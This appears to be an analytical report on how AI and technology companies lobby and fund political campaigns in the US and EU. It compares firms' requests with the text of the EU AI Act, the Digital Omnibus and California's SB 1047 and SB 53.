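Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying, on all issues, in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. A subheading gives this sum as the total for April to June, but the article's second-quarter figures add up to only about $21.5 million, so the sum must cover six months. The total includes Snap, X and TikTok, whose main business is not training leading AI models, and appears to exclude Amazon, whose $4.36 million would not fit within it.

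Adding trade associations' lobbying spending to their members' also counts some money twice, because companies must include the lobbying share of their association dues in their own totals (Ropes & Gray, *Congress Issues New Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance*, 2009). The effect is small here, because the two associations that Issue One lists, TechNet and NetChoice, together spent only $500,000 in the second quarter.

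The Next Web gives a total of $21.25 million for the same quarter, very close to Issue One's, but this is a coincidence because the two totals cover different companies. The Next Web counts the seven largest American technology companies, including Amazon and Tesla, and leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and TikTok.

Bloomberg Government counts AI lobbying revenue by issue rather than by company, so a hospital group or an arms maker can add to the total. Its *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports almost $130 million for 2025. That is more than the $109 million for the whole technology industry in the headline of its *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026). The AI figure can be larger only because much of the AI lobbying comes from other industries or from contracts that also cover other subjects.

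Even Bloomberg Government's own figures do not form a single series. It called the $37.2 million for the fourth quarter of 2025 a record. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) then reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the later "record". The second analysis must have counted more than the first, so part of the apparent rise from $37.2 million to $53 million reflects a change of method.

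Counting lobbyists has similar problems. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) describes a study by the consumer group Public Citizen, which found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. A lobbyist who spent one afternoon on an AI clause counts as much as one who worked on nothing else. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how hard any interest is lobbying, though it gives a fair idea of how many want a say in AI policy.

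The companies' own reports provide the most useful numbers for questions about frontier developers. Issue One's total is better for judging the political influence of large technology companies, and Bloomberg Government's is better for judging how many groups have joined the debate.

### Why do they spend so little?

These sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Nvidia's reported lobbying spending in 2025 was about $23 per million dollars of revenue, based on revenue of roughly $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. Meta spent about $19 million in the first three quarters of 2026, less than one cent for every $100 of its 2025 revenue.

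In 1972, the economist Gordon Tullock asked why businesses didn't spend far more on politics if money could buy government decisions. American campaign spending was then about $200 million, and government decisions were worth many times that to the businesses they affected. A company that could turn $1 million of political spending into $100 million of profit should keep spending until the next million no longer paid for itself.

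In "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued that most campaign money comes from individuals, who give modest amounts because they enjoy taking part in politics, much as they might give to a charity. They also reviewed about 40 studies of whether contributions changed legislators' votes. In roughly three out of four cases, the contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to push votes against the donors' wishes.

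Their answer is reassuring about campaign contributions at the time, but it does not settle the question for AI. The law then limited contributions to candidates, and super PACs did not yet exist. Votes also come late in the legislative process, so studying them can miss earlier influence. A lobbyist who persuades a committee to drop an audit requirement does not need to change anyone's vote on the final bill.

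Evidence on lobbying itself can look much more alarming. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) estimated that companies gained more than $220 for each dollar they spent lobbying for a temporary tax cut on foreign profits, which Congress passed in 2004. But the companies that lobbied were those with the most foreign profits to bring home, and each would have received the tax cut even if it had not lobbied. The figure compares the whole benefit with one side's spending, and does not show what an extra dollar of lobbying achieved.

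That difference between the average dollar and the next one explains part of Tullock's puzzle. Suppose a rule would cost a developer $1 billion. If its first $2 million of lobbying cuts the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points, the developer saves $50 million on average. If the next $2 million cuts the chance by only a tenth of a point, it saves $1 million on average, less than the lobbying costs. The developer should therefore stop at $2 million. That lobbying is extremely profitable, but an observer might see the small budget and conclude that lobbying hardly works.

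There are good reasons to expect the benefits to run out this quickly. A legislator has time for only so many meetings, and the twentieth lobbyist will probably repeat what the first one said. Companies are also subject to the reluctance to pay for shared benefits that Olson described, since each can leave the others to pay for lobbying for a federal law that would help them all. On issues such as export controls, rich companies lobby against one another, which may leave policy about where it would have been if none had spent anything.

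Some of the most valuable access to government costs almost nothing. Issue One points out that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both sit on a White House advisory council on AI, and it presents such access as something the industry bought with lobbying and campaign money. Lobbying, at least, is a doubtful explanation, since Nvidia spends only about a fifth as much on it as Meta does. A government that wants an American lead in AI would probably listen to the head of the leading chipmaker anyway.

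Another explanation is that the threat of spending may be enough. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan developed this idea in "The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions" (2013). In their model, an interest group tells a candidate that it will give money to the opponent unless the candidate cooperates. If the candidate gives in, the group doesn't spend the money, and no contribution appears in public records. The threat is stronger if the group can spend without limit, which American law now allows.

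### Super PACs and hidden donors

A candidate's campaign can accept only limited amounts from each donor, and nothing from a corporation. But in 2010, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that corporations may spend unlimited amounts on political messages if they do not coordinate with candidates. The same year, an appeals court ruled in *SpeechNow.org* that groups that only spend independently may accept unlimited donations. These groups became known as super PACs.

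Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but the named donor may be another organisation. A nonprofit "social welfare" group can campaign as long as politics is not its main purpose, and it generally does not have to disclose its donors. If an investor gives $5 million to such a nonprofit, which later gives $5 million to a super PAC, voters will see only the nonprofit's name.

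A limited liability company can hide a donor's identity. Delaware does not require the public document that creates such a company to name its owners, so a super PAC's donor list may include an obscure company. Federal law forbids donating in someone else's name, but to prove a violation, investigators have to show that the company merely passed on another person's money, and they may need bank records.

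Super PACs must report large advertising purchases within a day or two as an election approaches, but they do not have to identify all their donors that quickly. If a donor waits until the last two weeks of the campaign to give, voters may not learn the donor's name until after they have voted.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in funding commitments. Andreessen Horowitz's founders and Greg Brockman help finance it because they want a single national framework for AI. It supports candidates from both parties, partly through affiliated groups that each back candidates from only one party.

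Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, set up Public First to support candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the group's nonprofit arm. Anthropic announced the gift itself, but the nonprofit was not required to name the donor.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an exaggeration, given Anthropic's donation, but the two sides did start with very different amounts. Anthropic, like the companies funding the other side, has a commercial stake in the rules.

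Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections vary even more than lobbying totals:

- In April, Michael Beckel of Issue One said that major AI companies and investors had put almost $200 million into super PACs, according to Fortune (2026).
- By the summer, technology companies had pledged at least $265 million to super PACs, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*.
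- At the end of September, the headline of a Scripps News report by Terpstra (2026), in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, gave a much lower figure.
- The advocacy group behind Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* gives the highest figure, in a discussion that also covers Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft.

Totals vary partly because they may measure money pledged, transferred or spent. A donor may pledge $50 million, transfer $25 million this year and see the super PAC spend $10 million of it before November. A headline could accurately use any of these numbers. The totals also depend on who counts as an AI donor. A technology billionaire who gives to a party's general election fund may care mostly about taxes or immigration, and including such gifts can add hundreds of millions of dollars to the total.

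Transfers between affiliated groups can also cause double counting. If donors give $50 million to a main super PAC and it passes $20 million to its affiliates, the groups together will report receipts of $70 million, even though donors gave only $50 million. An accurate total excludes these transfers and includes only money the groups had received by a stated date.

### What a win rate proves

Super PACs often announce how many of their candidates won. That number means little unless the races were close, because most US House seats are safe for one party or the other, and sitting members rarely lose.

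Suppose a super PAC supports 50 candidates. Forty-five are in safe seats, each with a 98% chance of winning, and five are in close races, each with a 50% chance. Without any help, about 47 of them would win, for a success rate of 93%. If the super PAC's money raised the chances of the five close candidates to 60%, which would be a large effect, it would gain only half a seat on average, and the success rate would rise to 94%.

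Giving money to a candidate who is sure to win may still make sense because it may buy the winner's goodwill, but the election result cannot show whether it did.

A contested primary for an open seat is more informative, and Leading the Future chose one for its first public attack. In November 2025 it announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the state's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act. Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary winner is almost certain to win the seat.

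Even in Bores's race, the vote was a poor measure of opinion about AI. The advertisements against him attacked his past job at the data company Palantir and its work for the immigration authorities, not his AI bill. They also brought him publicity and helped him raise money. Several well-known candidates were running, so the result alone doesn't show how many votes he lost or gained because of the advertisements.

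A better test would compare many similar races. Researchers could list the races that a super PAC seriously considered entering, then check whether the candidates it favored beat their earlier polls by more in the races it entered than in the others. They would need to account for opposing spending and for the super PAC's tendency to choose candidates who were already gaining support.

### How to tell whether legislators are afraid

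The most important effect of an attack may be on people who are not in the race. If a super PAC spends $10 million against one candidate and 400 other legislators take it as a warning, the warning has cost $25,000 per legislator. It can work even if the targeted candidate wins, because a legislator may decide that an AI bill is not worth an expensive and unpleasant primary, even one they expect to survive.

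The cryptocurrency industry offers a precedent. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $10 million on advertisements against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary. The advertisements were not about cryptocurrency. Fairshake then spent about $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. In June 2025, 18 Senate Democrats voted for a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital coins tied to the value of the dollar. The spending seems to have deterred senators from opposing the industry, but some of the 18 may have thought the law was good, or preferred weak rules to none.

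Comparing legislators who face a difficult primary with those who are retiring can help distinguish deterrence from ordinary disagreement. After a super PAC names its first target, legislators facing a difficult primary should become less willing to sponsor AI bills or defend them in committee. Retiring legislators should change much less, because they have no election to lose. If both groups lose interest at the same rate, the cause is probably something else, such as a change in public opinion or an instruction from party leaders.

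Drafts, amendments and lists of co-sponsors are better places to look for the influence of this spending than final votes, since a frightened legislator will try to stop a difficult bill from reaching a vote. Confidential interviews are also useful with legislative staff, who may know why a clause disappeared, although they have reasons to blame outside money for their own side's defeats.

Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills, according to an American Action Forum count cited by POGO, and about half aim to reduce harm. Introducing a bill takes little effort and most bills never become law, so a super PAC that wanted to prevent regulation could ignore nearly all of them and threaten only the few legislators able to get one passed.

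## Comparing what firms asked for with what European law says

Spending totals show how hard firms tried to influence a law, but not whether they succeeded. Comparing what a firm requested with what legislators wrote is a better way to find out. EU laws suit this method because they pass through several published versions. The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, each propose amendments. Negotiators then agree on a final text.

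### How to compare a request with a law

Researchers start with the firms' own papers. The Commission publishes the replies to its consultations, and Germany's lobby register includes position papers that companies have sent to the federal government. Journalists and campaigners obtain other papers through freedom-of-information requests. Researchers date each of the firms' requests, because a paper written after a draft appeared cannot have influenced that draft. They then compare the request with the old law, the first proposal, every later draft and the final text, and list everyone else who asked for the same thing.

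Some matches between a firm's request and the law are much better evidence of influence than others. Suppose a firm asks for a two-year delay to an audit rule. If legislators relax the rule in some other way, they may just share the firm's view that it was too strict. A two-year delay is stronger evidence because it matches the request more closely, and a clause that repeats an odd phrase from the firm's paper suggests that somebody in the legislature had read the paper.

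The comparison should also include requests that were refused. If a firm asks for 20 changes and gets five, a researcher who looks only at those five will find that the law followed the firm's wishes every time. A researcher who starts with all the requests in the firm's papers will find a success rate of 25%. Even that figure may overstate the firm's influence, because some of the five changes might have happened without it.

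### OpenAI's request and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Legislators had to decide how to treat models with many possible uses. One option was to class such a model as high-risk in itself, because a customer might use it for a high-risk purpose.

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper arguing against this. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of its language model, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever applies AI to a high-risk task. OpenAI's paper became public only when TIME published it in Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water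 Down AI Regulation* (2023), which contrasted it with the company's public calls for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI eventually got what it wanted. In December 2022 the Council adopted a position that would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Parliament's version of June 2023 did not treat these systems as inherently high-risk, and gave "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* says that OpenAI had encouraged that separate category, and concludes that the lobbying succeeded.

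OpenAI's request matches the text of the law, but two much larger companies had asked for the same thing, and the argument that risk depends on how a model is used has some merit. A model that writes poems and also ranks job applicants is dangerous only when it ranks applicants. The argument is weaker when the model itself is faulty, because every product built on it inherits the fault and often only the developer can fix it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* reports that OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its comments. That may explain why the company wrote its paper, but it doesn't show what effect the paper had.

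Even the shorter list of duties nearly disappeared. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, initially without penalties. Mistral, a Paris company founded earlier that year, had made a similar case. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products, not the models underneath them. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and shareholder, had been France's digital minister until 2022.

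Mistral had unusually good access to the French government, but France also had its own reason to protect a promising national company. The position papers don't show how far each of these explains France's stance. They do show that Mistral, a European start-up, wanted much the same thing as its American rivals. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft.

The three governments lost on the main point, because the AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, imposes legal duties and treats codes as a way to comply with them. It requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above a certain amount of training computation, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious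 incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Who shaped the code of practice?

The European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but developers must obey the underlying law whether or not they sign. Signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply.

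Thirteen scientists led the drafting, and more than 1,000 people and organisations took part. But Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* complains that leading American developers also had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reports a similar complaint about "structural advantages" from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence.

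The Commission had a reason to treat developers differently, since a voluntary code would achieve little if they refused to sign it. But this also meant that developers could threaten not to sign, which no university or charity could do.

In early 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The third draft, released in March, made it optional for developers to assess some risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by the CDT (2025), warned that outside assessors would then examine only the risks the developer had chosen. Companies building on the model might also learn nothing about the risks left out.

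The drafters reasoned that developers cannot foresee every use of a model, so the companies that apply it should answer for violations of people's rights. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* describes the final version as an attempt at compromise. Fundamental rights are still not on the list of risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess, but those developers must draw up their own lists of other risks that might be systemic.

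The drafters' reasoning closely resembles OpenAI's 2022 argument in substance, and Meta complained before the change, but neither fact shows who persuaded the drafters. A better test would compare the version that developers saw early with the next public draft. If passages that developers disliked disappeared between the two, the early access probably mattered.

Counting commitments would be a poor test because a single commitment in the final code can combine several earlier ones. The third draft had 18 commitments, of which 16 applied only to models with systemic risk, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final code has 12.

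Officials acknowledged that developers had influenced the code. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", Verdict reports. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, said that developers "obtained important concessions" but that legislators had secured provisions on rights and copyright, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, so it either wanted larger concessions or objected to the code altogether.

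### Two requests in the Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to existing digital laws. One part would amend the AI Act, and the other would amend data and privacy laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, published by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in January 2026, compares eight of the proposed changes with industry position papers. Seven matched what large technology companies or their associations had requested. The eighth would allow more decisions about people to be made without human involvement, and the groups concluded that insurers' lobbying had mattered most for that change. The groups oppose the whole package, but their comparison is more believable because they attributed one change mainly to another industry.

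The table traces two of the changes from the original law to the final one. DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and CCIA are trade associations whose members include large technology companies. The source for the Commission's proposed dates is the law firm CMS, and the source for the final rules is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026).

| | Registering systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | Starting date for high-risk rules |
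|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | A company that claims an exemption for a system in a high-risk area must still list it in an EU database | 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, a year later for AI in regulated products |
| Industry's request | DigitalEurope: abolish registration and the databases. Dot Europe: no registration if the company gives concrete reasons for the exemption | DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after standards appear. CCIA: at least 12 months after standards, codes or guidance. Meta: pause the law first |
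| Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Delete the duty to register exempt systems | Six months (stand-alone) or 12 months (products) after the Commission confirms that standards and other support are ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Final law, July 2026 | Keep the duty but ask for less information | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for products |

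The Commission's proposal on registration matched Dot Europe's request almost exactly. The database lets outsiders see which companies have exempted themselves, so removing the duty to register would have made doubtful exemptions much harder to spot.

The Commission's proposal only loosely matched industry's request on timing, because industry asked for a delay that lasted as long as the standards took and the Commission offered one with a limit. If standards for stand-alone systems had been ready on 1 January 2027, DigitalEurope's formula would have delayed the rules until at least January 2028, and the Commission's until July 2027. If the standards had been ready a year later, DigitalEurope's date would have moved to at least January 2029, but the Commission's deadline would still have been 2 December 2027.

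Some of the other matches are also weaker than a count of seven suggests. In August 2025, Google asked Germany to let companies refuse people's requests for their personal data when answering would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting companies refuse people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Both changes would make it easier to refuse requests, but the Commission's test would not let a company refuse a sincere request just because answering it would take too much effort.

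DigitalEurope also wanted the law to say that data with names replaced by codes is not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. The Commission proposed something very similar, but it could have been following the EU's highest court, which had already ruled in September 2025 that such data is not always personal for everyone who holds it.

On AI training, the Commission's proposal matches the industry's requests much more closely. CCIA and DigitalEurope asked for a clearer right to train models on personal data under "legitimate interest", a rule that lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The Commission proposed a new GDPR article on that legal basis. Almost every trade association and company had lobbied on the subject, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Because so many lobbied,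 industry influence is more plausible, but the proposal cannot be credited to any one firm.

### What Parliament and the Council adopted

Legislators separated the AI part from the rest to change the high-risk deadlines before August 2026. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports, and the law took effect on 27 July.

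Three of the eight changes in the January comparison concerned the AI Act, and industry did less well on them in the final law than in the Commission's proposal.

Companies asked for a delay and got one of 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for AI in products. Parliament and the Council chose the latest dates that the Commission's proposal allowed and dropped the option of an earlier start. But because the dates are fixed, companies get no automatic extension if the standards are late again.

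Firms failed to get the registration duty removed. Böcker and Strehlau (2026), in *Provisional Agreement on the AI Omnibus*, write that legislators kept the duty "in full". That is slightly overstated, because the law reduces the information that companies must submit. National authorities can still demand a company's reasons for exempting its system.

The third change concerned sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. Google asked for the same permission for all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the final law grants it. The Commission had wanted to allow this whenever it was "necessary", but legislators restored the stricter test of "strictly necessary". A developer must show that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough, must not pass the sensitive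 data on, and must delete it after correcting the bias.

A researcher who looked only at the Commission's proposal would therefore count three successes for industry. In the final law, industry clearly succeeded on one request, succeeded with conditions on another, and lost on the main point of the third.

Legislators also added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They gave existing AI generators four months to start marking their output as artificial, instead of the six the Commission had proposed. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law also extends the powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models with help from a scientific panel. Developers may prefer one supervisor in Brussels to 27 national ones, so this change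 is not necessarily a defeat for them.

The other five changes are not yet law. The Council of the EU announced its position on the data part on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that this position would open personal data to AI training. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) describes a huge lobbying campaign on this part of the package, with support from Germany and Ireland. After what happened to registration, it is too early to count any of these five changes as a success for industry.

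### Other reasons for the same changes

The official explanation for the delay is that the technical standards, which tell companies how to meet the law's general requirements, were not ready. The European committees that write them were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Enforcing the requirements on time could have penalised companies for not following standards that did not yet exist.

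Late standards are a good explanation for the delay, but not for the rest of the package. They did not require the Commission to delete a database entry or make it easier to train models on personal data. Industry also has some influence over the standards, because company experts help write them.

Competitiveness policy explains more. The Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* presents simpler laws as a way to strengthen the European economy. According to the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission has proposed ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects including farming, chemicals and defence. AI developers can hardly have caused such a broad campaign. The Commission would probably have proposed simplifying some digital law without them, but competitiveness policy alone does not explain why it chose these clauses.

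National governments pressed for changes too. The packages followed a call from EU leaders, and Germany proposed limiting people's right to see their data. But Google had lobbied Germany on the same subject, so a government's request may have originated with a company. If the papers' dates show that a ministry held a position before any company wrote to it about the issue, the company probably wasn't the source.

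The US government also put pressure on the EU, with President Trump repeatedly threatening tariffs in response to its regulation of American technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reasonably treat these threats as support for the companies' own campaign, but the threats also make the companies' contribution harder to isolate. For example, a Commission official might have delayed the AI Act for fear of tariffs on European cars, without having read any of Meta's papers.

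European companies also wanted looser rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. Some of these companies later formed a permanent lobby group with access to the Commission's president, according to *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* (Stan, 2026). The group's lobbying cannot explain the new AI law, because its creation was reported a week after Parliament's vote.

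One of the longest disputes in the negotiations was over AI in products that already had their own safety laws. Legislators moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent rules under machinery law. This change mainly helps manufacturers, many of them European, and does little for a company that sells access to a chatbot.

Several of these causes probably worked together. Late standards made some delay hard to avoid, and competitiveness policy made the Commission receptive to requests for looser rules. Industry's influence is easiest to see in details such as the registration clause, where the Commission adopted a specific request that the other causes don't explain.

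### What the companies say

The Business and Human Rights Centre invited the companies and associations to respond to the January comparison. Its summary, *EU*, records no reply from Google, Meta or Microsoft, and CCIA declined to comment. DigitalEurope rejected the campaigners' claims, but the summary links that response mainly to a second report, about a planned consumer law. Companies often ignore such invitations, so the lack of a reply does not show that they accept the comparison.

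Malte Lohan, who runs the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, argues in defence that Europeans want simpler rules as much as Americans do. The list of European companies asking for a pause supports him. But companies of any nationality can want rules that are too weak for the public's good.

Many businesses are unhappy with the results of the EU's simplification campaign. Politico spoke to 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, and firms complained that the campaign was slow, costly and complicated (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). A representative of the lobby group BusinessEurope said that efforts to reduce burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of low-level talks. These complaints cover the whole campaign rather than AI rules alone, and one of the companies quoted, INEOS, makes chemicals.

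On AI, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act demands too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The law firm White & Case likewise advises clients that the delay gives them more time but does not materially reduce the work.

A company's dissatisfaction with a law is weak evidence that its lobbying failed. A company that hopes for a one-year delay may ask for two years, get one, and still complain in public to prepare for its next request.

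### Meetings and money in Brussels

The EU's transparency register lists almost 18,000 organisations that try to influence EU policy, along with their own estimates of what they spend. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that the digital industry's yearly lobbying spending rose by about a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. It also counted the equivalent of about 890 full-time digital-industry lobbyists in 2025, up from 699 in 2023 and more than the number of members of the European Parliament (720).

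Digital Journal's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) reports record lobbying spending by large energy and chemicals companies as well as technology companies.

The Financial Times compared the register with records of meetings since the 2024 European election. Andersen (2026), in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, reports the results:

| | Meetings with EU policymakers since June 2024 | Declared yearly lobbying spending |
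|---|---|---|
| Google | 302 | €5.5–6 million |
| Apple | 257 | €8–9 million |
| Amazon | 239 | €9–10 million |
| WWF (environmental group) | 431 | not given |
| Transport & Environment (environmental group) | 410 | not given |

Each of these three American companies had more meetings than any single European company. But Google had the most meetings of the three and declared the least spending, so neither figure can be used to estimate the other. The two environmental groups met policymakers more often than Google did, yet environmental organisations struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy, so access evidently does not guarantee influence.

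The subjects of a firm's meetings are more useful to know than the total number. Only 22 of Google's 302 meetings, about 7%, were about the Digital Omnibus. It can also be useful to know which politicians a firm met. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl report that Meta met far-right members of the European Parliament 38 times between the 2024 election and January 2026, compared with once in the whole previous five-year term. Those parties had gained seats, so a company that only wanted to reach more of Parliament would also have met them more often, though the increase might have been smaller.

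All these figures are incomplete. The spending figures, like the American ones, cover more than AI. The meeting rules cover commissioners, managers and members of Parliament, but not the junior officials who often write the first draft. The Financial Times found errors and gaps in the meeting records, corrected some by hand and calls its totals estimates.

Members of Parliament have also held about 29,000 meetings with organisations that are not on the register. Many of these organisations may be schools, charities or local businesses with little interest in AI. But searching only for registered lobbyists will miss all of these meetings, so a search for meetings about a particular law should start with the published diaries of the politicians who negotiated it.

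## Comparing what firms asked for with what American law says

Drafts of American bills are also published, and companies often put their requests in letters to the committee or governor considering a bill. Most of the relevant laws are state laws, because Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Firms have therefore tried to soften individual state bills and to persuade the federal government to override them.

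### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists other duties in SB 1047 that a later California law weakened or dropped, including annual outside audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Fines could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

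In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it. The company wanted to limit the state's power to sue over safety practices before harm occurred. It also wanted to drop a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to delete a rule requiring cloud companies to identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model.

Legislators amended the bill in August. They largely granted the request about lawsuits, allowing fines only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They dropped the agency but gave some of its work to a board, and they kept the customer checks. They also removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state, which many opponents had attacked.

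The amendments are unusually good evidence of a company's influence. They came a few weeks after the letter and matched specific requests in it, and Wiener said they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. But Anthropic still gave the bill only cautious support. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain.

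OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, as did Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and not appropriately based on risk. This omits part of Newsom's explanation. In his veto message, he objected to strict standards for large models that perform harmless tasks, but he also criticized the bill for ignoring smaller models, which he said might be just as dangerous. Covering those as well would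 have made the bill broader, which its corporate opponents did not want.

### What SB 53 kept

A year later, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The focus on large models was therefore probably not his decisive objection to SB 1047. The two bills differ more in what they require of developers.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan and to report serious incidents, most of them within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. It does not ban the release of dangerous models, require outside audits or make cloud companies check their customers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model with $1 billion in computing costs.

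Industry pressure explains some of this. San Francisco Public Press reports that Wiener softened SB 53 after technology lobbyists complained that early drafts were too restrictive. A draft from July 2025 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the focus on transparency as partly a response to the controversy over SB 1047, and a group of academics whom Newsom had asked for advice also recommended more transparency. After the veto of SB 1047, Wiener had good reason to write a milder bill even without pressure from lobbyists.

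In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains a much narrower version of this idea. Developers can meet its incident-reporting rule by following a federal rule that the state accepts as equivalent, but they must still publish their safety plans. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed.

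### New York's bill after the vote

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had lobbied against it without success and then turned to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). A New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it the following year, so a group that loses the vote in the 213-member legislature can still lobby the governor for changes.

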